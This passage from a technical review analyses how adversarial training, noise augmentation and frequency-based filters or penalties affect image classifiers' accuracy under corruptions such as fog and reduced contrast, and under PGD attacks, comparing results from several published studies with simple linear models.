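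The filter helps much less under noise, with gains of 5 to 7 points. It still lets through about 22% of the energy of flat-spectrum noise, and the network was not trained on any kind of noise. Even so, the filtered network has the same average accuracy as the Gaussian model and a better mCE.

Despite its name, the high-pass filter, with a bandwidth of 31, removes only 63 of the 1,024 frequencies: the uniform component and the waves that run exactly along the rows or columns. On CIFAR-10, the network that receives the filtered images does worse than the natural model on every corruption. It loses 14 to 18 points under noise, but only 2 under fog and 4 under reduced contrast.

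On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues applied a low-pass filter of bandwidth 45 and a high-pass filter of bandwidth 223 to images of 224 by 224 pixels. Without a filter, accuracy was 57.2% under fog and 44.5% under reduced contrast. The low-pass filter lowered these figures to 40.3% and 34.7%, while the high-pass filter raised them to 64.6% and 49.1%. The high-pass filter also lowered accuracy by about one point on clean images and reduced it on the other ten corruptions in the test. The paper's general claim that a high-pass filter lowers accuracy under every corruption therefore holds on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

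The improvement under fog fits the hypothesis, but it has another possible cause. Fog brightens the whole image, and the high-pass filter removes uniform brightening before the image reaches the network. The network may do better because its input contains less fog, rather than because it relies more on fine detail.

### Which natural model, and how accurate on clean images

Averaged over severities, the adversarially trained network scores 77.0% under reduced contrast in both papers. The natural model scores 92.2% in Ford and colleagues' tests and 82.3% in Yin and colleagues', so adversarial training appears to lower accuracy by either 15 points or 5. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports only 76.4% for its natural ResNet-18.

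The three natural models are within two points of one another under fog, so the difference must come from something specific to contrast. Preprocessing is one possible cause, because this corruption would barely affect a network that rescales every image to a standard contrast before classifying it. It is also unclear which natural model Ford and colleagues used. Their text describes it as another of Mądry and colleagues' released networks, which would make the 15-point gap the fairer comparison, but their table labels it as a Wide-ResNet-28-10, the architecture that they trained themselves.

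The adversarially trained network is also 9 points less accurate than Yin and colleagues' natural model before anyone corrupts the images. Subtracting each model's corrupted accuracy from its own clean accuracy shows how much the corruption itself costs. These are the losses in percentage points, from Yin and colleagues' figures:

| Corruption | Natural | Gaussian | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
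| Contrast | 14.0 | 36.7 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 6.3 | 21.8 | 14.6 |
| Brightness | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

On this measure, the adversarially trained network is clearly weaker than the natural one under fog but slightly stronger under reduced contrast. The contrast result reverses with Ford and colleagues' natural model, because that model has a clean accuracy of about 95% and loses only 3 points. The Gaussian model's losses are large with either baseline.

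Subtracting clean accuracy is an imperfect correction, because a less accurate model has fewer correct answers to lose and the images it gets right are probably the easier ones. But at the highest severity, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under reduced contrast is 32 points below its clean accuracy, compared with about 9 points for Ford and colleagues' natural model. That difference is too large to come from these effects.

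Brightness does not fit the frequency account well. Brightening an image mostly changes its uniform component, which is the lowest frequency. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but brightening the image adds almost nothing to that loss. At the highest severity, Kireev and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 distance from the clean image of 12.95 for brightness and 10.20 for fog, so the size of the change does not explain the result. A more likely reason is that ordinary photographs vary in overall brightness, so any classifier learns to tolerate it.

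### Why average accuracy and mCE disagree

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raises average accuracy on the corruptions from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error (mCE) worsens from 100 to 108. The two measures can disagree because average accuracy counts every percentage point equally, whereas mCE averages the ratios of the model's errors to a baseline's. Yin and colleagues use their naturally trained model as the baseline instead of AlexNet.

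Adversarial training cuts the error under frosted glass blur from 43.2% to 19.8%, a drop of 23 points that lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.46. It raises the error under brightness from 5.1% to 13.0%, an increase of only 8 points, but this raises the ratio from 1 to 2.55. The loss on brightness therefore affects the mCE almost three times as much as the gain on glass blur.

The ratio for fog is 2.73. The mean of the thirteen ratios excluding fog and brightness is 0.84, which on its own would make adversarial training look like a clear improvement. The brightness loss comes almost entirely from lower clean accuracy, so the mCE of 108 is partly a penalty for clean errors. Using AlexNet as the baseline would reduce this penalty, because AlexNet makes many errors even on the easy corruptions.

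### Smaller training perturbations

The released network was trained against perturbations of up to 8/255, a limit chosen for resisting attacks. Kireev and colleagues found that a much smaller limit works better on corruptions. Their ResNet-18 averaged 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after natural training, 82.7% with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 and 73.8% with 8/255. The larger limit lowers clean accuracy by more than the extra robustness makes up for.

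They also give results for each corruption over a range of ℓ2 limits, which separates the effect of clean accuracy from the effect on fog and contrast:

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
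| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The model with a limit of 0.1 has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, 1.5 points below the natural model's. Its accuracy under brightness is also close to the natural model's, but it is 11 points lower under fog and 13 points lower under reduced contrast. The drop in clean accuracy is too small to explain these losses. All the models in this series come from the same training code, so the doubt about baselines does not apply. This is the best evidence that adversarial training itself makes CIFAR-10 models worse under both corruptions.

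Accuracy under noise and most kinds of blur is highest at an intermediate limit, whereas accuracy under fog and reduced contrast falls steadily as the limit increases from its smallest value, so no limit avoids the trade-off entirely.

Penalizing the loss gradient, without noise or an adversary in training, has a similar effect. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, the penalty lowered accuracy to 83.1% under fog and 68.1% under reduced contrast, but raised it under noise. The similarity fits Bishop's result, described earlier, that training with small noise amounts to such a penalty. But the penalty raised average accuracy to only 78.3%, so it does not explain the full benefit of either method.

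The way a model meets noise in training matters too. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on noisy images, all with the same noise level, does worse when there is less noise than it is used to. They call this σ-overfitting. Leaving half of each training batch clean reduces the problem:

| Corruption | Natural | All images noisy | Half the images noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
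| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 58.4 | 66.3 |

When half the training images are clean, accuracy under blur rises instead of falling, so the losses that Ford and colleagues found there probably come from the way they added noise. They drew a random noise level for each image, which Kireev and colleagues regard as a compromise between the two schemes. Including clean images also recovers more than 40% of the accuracy lost under fog and reduced contrast, perhaps because fine detail in those images remains useful during training. More than half of that loss remains, however, even though the model trained on the mixture is highly accurate on clean images.

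### What reducing contrast does to an image

Yin and colleagues class reduced contrast as a low-frequency corruption, but it does not single out low frequencies. Reducing contrast pulls every pixel value towards the mean of the image. If μ is the mean and c is the share of the contrast that remains, the new image is

$$X' = \mu + c\,(X-\mu).$$

Reducing contrast changes the image by X′ − X = −(1 − c)(X − μ), a faded negative of the original. This change has the same spectral shape as the image, strong at low frequencies and weak at high ones, so its high-frequency fraction is low. Yet every frequency component except the uniform one is multiplied by the same factor c, so low frequencies lose the same proportion of their strength as high ones.

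The two-feature classifier from earlier in the report cannot explain a loss of accuracy here. Multiplying both features by c multiplies the score by c, and its sign stays the same. Reduced contrast can only change the decision if something in the classifier does not shrink with the image. In a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the new score is

$$c\,w\cdot(X-\mu) + (w\cdot\mu + b).$$

The first part, the evidence from the picture, shrinks with c, while the second, the score of a plain grey image, stays the same. As the contrast falls, the classifier's output moves towards its output for a plain grey image.

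Suppose a plain grey image scores 1 point in favour of the wrong class, and the average evidence for the right class is 13 points after natural training and 3.55 after training with noise, as in the two-feature example. The natural classifier then stays correct until less than 8% of the contrast remains, but the noise-trained one fails below about 28%. This would also explain why a low-pass filter hurts under reduced contrast, because a model that no longer uses evidence from fine detail has less total evidence to outweigh a fixed offset.

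This reasoning comes from a toy model, not an experiment. A related argument about size may apply to deep networks. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore pixel changes of up to ε, and in a faded picture the patterns that distinguish the classes can become smaller than that. The example picture in the background section has broad stripes of amplitude 0.2 and fine stripes of amplitude 0.05. If ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, the fine stripes are below the limit at half contrast, where their amplitude is 0.025, and the broad stripes are below it at 15% contrast, where theirs is 0.030.

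The contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C keeps 75%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 15% of the contrast at its five severities. Kireev and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 distance of 9.51 between clean images and those at the highest severity. If that distance is 85% of the original contrast, the remaining 15% has a norm of about 1.7, which is roughly the most that an ℓ∞ adversary with a limit of 8/255 can add or remove (1.74). The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls most steeply at this severity, from 76.4% to 55.3%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a norm of about 5.5, which matches what remains at half contrast, where the Gaussian model's accuracy has already begun to fall.

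The match may be partly a coincidence. Adversarial training trains a network to give stable answers around ordinary training images, but it doesn't specify how the network should treat faint ones. The range of limits used by Kireev and colleagues allows an indirect test. Contrast accuracy falls steadily as the limit grows, as expected from the argument. But it has already dropped by 4 points at an ℓ2 limit of 0.01, when even the faintest images have a norm more than 150 times that limit.

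Comparing the limit with the whole picture is probably too crude, because a natural network's answer can depend on much smaller patterns. In two of the CIFAR-10 examples that Ford and colleagues plot, the attack found an error at a distance of 0.12 to 0.16. A limit of 0.1 is close to those distances, though 0.01 is still much smaller. A more direct test would vary the training limit and the contrast together and check whether accuracy depends on their ratio.

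Fog adds a bright haze that varies smoothly across the picture, and it lowers the contrast of what lies behind the haze. Because the haze is a coarse disturbance, fog tests the frequency account better than reduced contrast alone does, but part of the accuracy loss under fog may still come from the lower contrast.

### ImageNet and the stored JPEG files

On ImageNet, the effect of noise training depends on how one stores the test images. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network both on corruptions that they applied in memory and on the JPEG files that come with the benchmark. These are averages over the five severities:

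| Corruption | Natural, in memory | Gaussian, in memory | Natural, JPEG | Gaussian, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Fog | 59.9 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

With images corrupted in memory, the model trained with Gaussian augmentation is about 6 points less accurate than the natural model under both fog and reduced contrast. On the JPEG files, this gap almost disappears because compression lowers the natural model's accuracy more, by 9 points under reduced contrast compared with 3 for the noise-trained model. One plausible reason is that compression damages the fine detail that gave the natural model its advantage. Compression also removes most of the benefit of Gaussian augmentation under noise. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained model's accuracy falls from 57% in memory to 10% on the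 JPEG files, which look almost the same to a person.

Yin and colleagues also applied the ImageNet corruptions in memory and found that Gaussian augmentation reduced accuracy somewhat more, from 57.2% to 47.4% under fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% under reduced contrast. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because it stores its images uncompressed.

Neither group tested an adversarially trained ImageNet model. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues tested two that other researchers had trained, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 with an extra layer for removing noise. They used the stored JPEG files.

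| Corruption | ResNet-50, natural | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, natural | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
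| Average of 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Both adversarially trained models lose nearly all their accuracy under fog and reduced contrast, so storing the images as JPEGs does not hide the effect for this kind of training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is about 15 points less accurate than the naturally trained one on clean images. That gap would account for its loss under brightness changes, but not for its losses of 40 points under fog and 31 points under reduced contrast.

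The other half of the prediction fails here, since neither model gains under Gaussian noise and both lose about half their accuracy under defocus blur. This may be partly because the training limit was too large for this purpose, as Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies used public models without adjusting it. But when they tuned the limit themselves on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, average accuracy on the corruptions rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%, a tenth of the gain on CIFAR-10. The frequency account may explain this, because natural ImageNet networks already make little use of the finest waves, as the margin measurements showed, so adversarial training has less of that dependence to remove.

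Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, where an attacker adds the same perturbation to every image. Accuracy rose from 11.4% to 20.1% under Gaussian noise and from 28.2% to 42.3% under pixelation, but fell from 18.1% to 4.3% under fog and from 14.7% to 4.8% under reduced contrast.

Noise training did much better in the same study. Rusak and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 further, with strong noise on half of the images. Its average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while its accuracy fell by about 2 points on fog and not at all on reduced contrast. This may not be a way around the trade-off, because the test used the JPEG files, on which Ford and colleagues' noise-trained model also lost almost no accuracy. The CIFAR-10-C results for half-noisy training suggest that a loss would reappear on uncompressed images.

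### Handwritten digits

Rusak and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits. It was more accurate than a naturally trained network under fog (63% against 50%) but less accurate under brightness (27% against 88%), the reverse of what happens with photographs.

Ford and colleagues explain that this network resists small pixel changes by applying a threshold, treating everything below a certain value as black and everything above it as white. This works because MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white. But brightening the image can push the black background over the threshold. Large noise also pushes pixels across it, so the network is less accurate than a naturally trained one under Gaussian noise, at 78.2% compared with 96.9%. Because the network relies on thresholding, its robustness to small perturbations has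 little to do with spatial frequency.

### How later benchmarks report the trade-off

Later evaluations often report only averages. *RobustBench* (2020), a public collection and ranking of robust models, finds that models trained against ℓ∞ and especially ℓ2 perturbations tend to do significantly better on CIFAR-10-C than standard ones. It ranks models by average accuracy over corruptions and severities, though it also publishes a breakdown by corruption. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares adversarially trained models by averages over 19 corruptions, and reports that its method improves on the runner-up, standard adversarial training, by 0.57%.

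Differences of that size are small compared with the losses an average can hide. Kireev and colleagues' best ℓ2 model gains almost 9 points on average, even though it loses accuracy under fog and reduced contrast. Averages within a family of corruptions can hide losses too. The same model's average for the digital family, which includes contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, rises from 79.2% to 82.6%.

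## Whether relying on low frequencies makes a model robust

Adversarially trained models keep most of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 when a filter removes the fine waves, and it is tempting to conclude that this is why they are robust. That conclusion mixes up three claims:

- **Correlation:** robust models rely more on low frequencies than other models do.
- **Sufficiency:** making a model rely on low frequencies is enough to make it robust.
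- **Necessity:** a model cannot be robust unless it relies on low frequencies.

The correlation could hold while the other two claims are false, for example if adversarial training makes a model robust and reliant on low frequencies through separate mechanisms. Relying on low frequencies could also add some robustness without being sufficient or necessary for it.

There is good evidence that relying on low frequencies correlates with robustness. Li and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 models and looked for the smallest perturbation that made each model assign each of 1,000 images to a preassigned wrong class. They calculated each model's half-power frequency, below which half of the perturbations' power lies. All the robust models had lower half-power frequencies than the baselines, and models with lower half-power frequencies took larger perturbations to fool on average. A smaller set of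 ImageNet models showed the same relation. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar pattern inside the networks, where the preferred frequencies of units in robust models were closer to those of neurons in the monkey visual cortex.

To test the other two claims, researchers have to give a model a frequency preference without adversarial training and then attack it.

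### Training on coarse waves alone

Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the simplest test, training a ResNet-18 without adversarial training on images passed through a half-width low-pass filter. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 92.03% on unfiltered test images and 91.45% on filtered ones, so it hardly used the high frequencies. But under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 0.05%, compared with 51.69% for an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the low-frequency networks scored 0%, while the adversarially trained ones scored 27.81% and 23.33%.

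These results rule out the simplest claim, that relying on low frequencies is enough to make a model robust. The perturbations shifted to the frequencies that the network used. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, their spectrum showed the square outline of the filter used in training. An ℓ∞ limit allows low-frequency waves to be as strong as high-frequency ones, so the attacker lost little by switching.

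The result is worse than the earlier two-feature example suggests. There, the smallest shift in any direction that flips the average input rises from 0.43 to 2 when the fine feature is deleted from the natural classifier. But the low band of a real image contains many waves of very different strengths, and natural training can still put large weights on the weaker ones, which an attacker can exploit. The filtered pictures are in effect 16 by 16 images, and natural training on small images gives no protection either.

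The adversarially trained network also seems to use the low band differently. With a quarter-width filter, it scored 12.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 than the low-frequency network, although the low-frequency network scored higher with wider filters. Adversarial training therefore makes the network rely more on the coarsest waves even within the low band, as the linear account predicts.

### Penalizing the difference that filtering makes

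Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, left the training images intact and changed the loss instead. If f(x) is the list of class scores that a network gives an image, their loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda_1\,\|f(x)-f(x^{\mathrm{low}})\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\,\|f(x)-f(x^{\mathrm{high}})\|_2^2,$$

where L is the usual classification loss and the other images are low-pass and high-pass filtered versions of x. The low-frequency penalty (λ₁) pushes the network to give the same scores when the fine waves are missing, and the high-frequency penalty (λ₂) does the same for the coarse ones.

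They tested this on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers, also 32 by 32 pixels) and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, under a PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.03, or about 8/255.

| Dataset | Low-frequency penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 12 |
| ImageNet subset | 0 | 36 |

The same low-frequency penalty therefore worked fairly well on SVHN and not at all on the other two datasets. Even there, accuracy under attack was 41% when the low-pass filter kept waves of up to 6 cycles, but 0% when it kept waves of up to 10.

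Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference to where each dataset's useful information lies. House numbers are recognizable from coarse waves, and a naturally trained SVHN network is already insensitive to the highest frequencies. In CIFAR-10, the useful information is spread over the whole spectrum, so a network that classifies the images well also learns fine features that an attacker can exploit. To test this, they removed the fine waves from CIFAR-10 and applied the low-frequency penalty to the filtered images. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to as much as 11%. This supports their explanation, but 11% is far below 41%. The datasets also differ in other ways, and each had its own network architecture.

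A linear model suggests another reason for the failures. There, f(x) − f(x^low) is just the contribution of the fine waves to the score. If the waves have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the low-frequency penalty averages

$$\lambda_1\sum_{k\,\in\,\mathrm{fine}} w_k^2\,S_k,$$

where w_k is again the weight on wave k and S_k the wave's variance across images. The ridge penalty from training with noise lacks the factor S_k. A large weight on a very weak wave is therefore expensive under noise but almost free under the filtering penalty. The filtering penalty limits reliance on fine waves, while an attacker exploits sensitivity to them. A deep network need not behave this way, but the argument shows how a model could rely very little on fine waves and still be easy to fool with them.

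The gains from using both penalties are harder to explain. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that features useful in both bands are mostly robust, and that the method works better when the information spans more frequencies. They checked their evaluation for gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attack although the model is still easy to fool. If the result holds, it counts against a simple preference for low frequencies, because on the ImageNet subset the network gained robustness only when it also had to recognize objects from high frequencies.

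### Steering the input gradient

A more direct way to change sensitivity is to act on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, took the Fourier transform of this gradient and rewarded the network for having more of it at low frequencies. Along one row of the transform, with magnitudes M₁ (lowest frequency) to M_l (highest), the quantity they increase is

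$$\sum_{i=1}^{l}\alpha_i\log M_i,$$

where α falls in equal steps from 1 to −1. Since the α values add up to zero, multiplying the whole gradient by a constant changes nothing. The reward therefore depends only on how the gradient is distributed over frequencies, and a network can increase it without reducing the gradient's overall size.

These are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10. The one-step attack changes each pixel value once, by the maximum allowed amount, and one-step adversarial training uses this attack.

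| Training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.1 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Natural, steered to low frequencies | 93.1 | 15.9 | 0 |
| One-step adversarial | 84.8 | 85.1 | 0.01 |
| One-step adversarial, steered to low frequencies | 79.9 | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| One-step adversarial with GradAlign | 80.1 | 54.3 | 47.0 |
| PGD adversarial | 79.3 | 54.0 | 49.6 |

Steering did not make the naturally trained network more robust. This isn't a severe test of whether relying on low frequencies is enough to make a model robust, because the shift was moderate, and stronger settings made overall performance worse. Chan and colleagues conclude that strong attacks involve more than high-frequency noise and can find errors elsewhere in the uneven loss surface of a network without adversarial training.

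Steering made a large difference in one-step adversarial training. Without it, the network learned to withstand only the one-step attack. But GradAlign, an earlier remedy for this failure that does not target frequency, worked just as well. Steering may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the network from exploiting the weakness of the one-step attack, with most of the robustness coming from the adversarial examples. Steering was also unreliable on SVHN, where its PGD accuracy averaged 19.6%, compared with 46.6% for GradAlign, and had a standard deviation of 16 points between runs.

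The effect on corruptions is clearer, because Chan and colleagues also reversed the sign of the reward to steer networks towards high frequencies. These are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10-C after one-step adversarial training:

| Test images | Steered high | Not steered | Steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2 | 84.8 | 79.9 |
| Fog | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Contrast | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
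| Impulse noise | 57.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 |

Steering towards low frequencies lowered accuracy on clean images by five points, which accounts for most of the loss under fog and all of the loss under reduced contrast. Steering towards high frequencies lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points and by more than six under both kinds of noise, but raised it by four points under fog and seven under reduced contrast. Results varied by several points between runs, but the pattern matches what the frequency account predicts. Frequency preference therefore seems to affect how a model handles corruptions, even when it does little by itself to protect against an attacker.

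### The frequencies that people use

People are hard to fool with small perturbations, so the frequencies they rely on might show which ones a robust model should use. In the noise-masking experiments described earlier, Subramanian and colleagues found that people depend mostly on a band from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. This band is in the middle of the range for a photograph 224 pixels wide. It is one octave wide, similar to the widths earlier studies found for letters and simple striped patterns. Noise at much lower frequencies hardly affected people's accuracy.

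Subramanian and colleagues found that, among adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the ℓ2 limit used in training, those with wider bands were more robust to attack. This result counts against their own suggestion that networks with a similarly narrow band might be more robust. The width of the band, its centre and the peak sensitivity to noise together explained 66% of the variation in robustness among adversarially trained networks. They leave open whether the relation is causal.

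### Networks guided by brain activity

The most direct test of causation is *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026). They started from ResNet-18 networks from an earlier study, none of which had adversarial training. Each network had been trained to classify images while making its internal representations resemble human brain scans of one of seven visual areas. Networks trained to match later areas, which respond to whole objects, were more robust than those trained to match early areas.

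Shao and colleagues attacked these networks and measured how the perturbations' power was distributed across frequencies. They compared ten networks, seven guided and three controls, with an ordinary baseline. The table gives the rank correlation between the gain in robustness and the change in each band's share of power.

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
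| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence that the human band matters than it seems. Robustness rose steadily from early to late visual areas, so any other property that changed steadily across those areas would also correlate with it.

To test whether relying on certain frequencies causes robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on a chosen frequency band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of the waves outside that band. This moves the crests of those waves to random positions but keeps their strength, so they no longer carry useful information about the object. They then attacked the networks with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

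Preserving only the human band made the networks less robust than the baseline, and scrambling more images made them even less robust. Preserving the low frequencies left robustness about the same or slightly better. Networks trained on a mixture, in which each scrambled image preserved either the human band or the lowest frequencies, were also less robust than the baseline. The attacks' spectra confirmed that training had shifted the networks towards the intended bands.

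The low-frequency networks' gains in robustness were also small for the size of their shift. Two of them, trained as much like the brain-guided networks as possible, shifted two to four times as far towards low frequencies as those networks did. Yet one was no more robust than any of the brain-guided networks, and the other only matched a guided network that had hardly shifted. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. They suggest that robustness may instead come from representing the images of each class in compact groups that are easy to separate.

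The linear account helps to explain why phase scrambling has such a small effect. A scrambled wave keeps its variance S_k but loses its covariance with the label. If half of the training images are scrambled, the best linear weight becomes

$$w_k = \frac{\tfrac12 C_k}{S_k},$$

which is half the natural weight however weak the wave is. Flat noise, by contrast, can remove almost all the weight from the weakest waves. In the natural two-feature classifier, halving the fine weight raises the smallest shift that flips the average input only from 0.43 to 0.56. Halving the coarse weight lowers it to 0.37. Training with noise had raised it to 1.80. The toy model therefore gives the same pattern as the experiments, with a small gain from favouring coarse waves and a loss from favouring finer ones. It also suggests that scrambling half the images is a weak way to imitate adversarial training.

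This limits how far the by-product conclusion extends. The experiments explain only the modest robustness of brain-guided networks, all of them ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes. Adversarial training might work differently, because it directly penalizes sensitivity to perturbations of a given size. Shao and colleagues also point out that they changed only the training images, whereas the brain's frequency preferences may depend on fixed features of its structure.

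### The case for a causal role

The best evidence that low frequencies help comes from a network built to rely on them. Li and colleagues put a fixed Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, in front of a ResNet-18, so that each pixel is replaced with a weighted average of its surroundings. The blur stays in place during testing, and the attacker can compute gradients through it. They report that this network was robust to both attacks and corruptions, at a level comparable to more elaborate methods, with a clean accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10.

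On a 32 by 32 image, this blur leaves 96% of the amplitude of a wave with 1 cycle, 50% at 4 cycles, 6% at 8 cycles and almost nothing at 16. But it weakens the picture and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency, so their ratio doesn't change. A linear model could undo the blur with weights 16 times as large at 8 cycles and about 66,000 times as large at 16. The blur helps only if training doesn't produce such weights, which is plausible for the finest waves. Shao and colleagues add that a blur layer changes the gradients used for learning and for attacks, which makes its effect on robustness hard to interpret.

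When Li and colleagues varied the width of the blur, accuracy on corrupted images peaked at an intermediate width on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, most of the other models lay close to the curve for the blurred networks, so frequency preference accounted for much of their accuracy on corruptions. The fit was worse on ImageNet, which suggests that some robust features in larger photographs are not coarse.

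Their networks guided by animal brains give similarly mixed evidence. In these experiments, neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond most strongly to about 2.7 cycles per image, and those in the monkey visual cortex to about 16.3. The mouse-guided network shifted further towards low frequencies and also gained more robustness. The perturbation size at which half of the attacks succeed rose from 1.25/255 to 2.89/255 for the mouse-guided network, but only from 1.84/255 to 2.46/255 for the monkey-guided one. Yet the monkey-guided network's half-power frequency hardly changed (from 0.316 to 0.306 of the sampling frequency), so something other than frequency probably produced its gain.

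The size of these gains may explain part of the conflict with Huang and colleagues. An attacker needed an average perturbation of 3.09/255 (standard deviation 1.61/255) to fool the mouse-guided network. The usual limit of 8/255 is three standard deviations above that average, so an attack at the limit would still succeed on nearly every image. A low-frequency preference could therefore more than double the perturbation an attacker needs and still leave accuracy near zero in the standard test.

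*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* found that AlexNet was more robust to adversarial perturbations when it had a low-pass filter before each step that shrinks the image representation. The filters prevent aliasing, where fine waves turn into false coarse ones during shrinking, so the added robustness may not come from relying on coarse waves in the original picture.

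Blurring the training images without keeping a filter in the network has mostly improved robustness to corruptions. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight network architectures on a mixture of clear and blurred images. The units of the trained networks responded most strongly at lower frequencies, and the networks were more accurate under most of the 19 ImageNet corruptions tested. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports better robustness to corruptions after training on videos that progress from blurred to sharp, as an infant's vision does. But in Shao and colleagues' tests, training on Jang and Tong's mixture of blur widths did not improve resistance to attack.

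One likely reason is that a network trained on both clear and blurred images can learn to use coarse waves while still using fine ones. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that such training made networks accurate over a broader range of frequencies. This helps when blur removes the fine waves, but it does not train the network to ignore a perturbation that adds them.

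A more ambitious training schedule did improve resistance to attack. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) changed the images during training to mimic how human sight develops from birth to age 25. The images start out blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, then gradually become normal. At the strongest setting tested, accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%. The attack was probably mild, since PGD reduces most naturally trained networks to about 0% at the usual limits. The gain is still large for a method that uses no adversarial examples.

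Lu and colleagues then trained networks with each part of the schedule alone. Blur helped mainly with blurred and JPEG-compressed images, whereas the contrast part improved robustness to most corruptions and to attacks. To imitate an infant's poor contrast vision, they deleted every Fourier component whose power fell below a set fraction of the strongest component's. This removes weak waves at any frequency. Most weak waves in photographs have high frequencies, but under the linear account the model discounts weak waves whatever their frequency. The result fits that account better than a simple rule in favour of low frequencies, though each comparison used only one trained network per condition.

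### Whether robustness requires low frequencies

A model does not always need to rely on low frequencies to be robust. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of frequencies in CIFAR-10 images, which moved the strong signal to the high frequencies, adversarial training still made a network fairly robust. The adversarially trained MNIST network, which relies on thresholding, is another counterexample.

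The question is harder for ordinary photographs, because their strongest frequencies are always the low ones. Bernhard and colleagues argue that robustness doesn't require relying on low frequencies there either. Their networks trained with both penalties show that a model need not rely on low frequencies exclusively. But those networks also had to recognize objects from low frequencies alone, so they don't show that a model can do without low frequencies.

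Adding either penalty to adversarial training made the network more robust on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alone gave 84% clean accuracy and 55% under attack. Adding a high-frequency penalty raised accuracy under attack to 60% without lowering clean accuracy. The low-frequency penalty also reached 60%, but clean accuracy fell to 79%. Bernhard and colleagues think this is because adversarial training already biases the network towards low frequencies, so pushing it further that way helps little. A network that already favours low frequencies may therefore become more robust by making better use of high ones.

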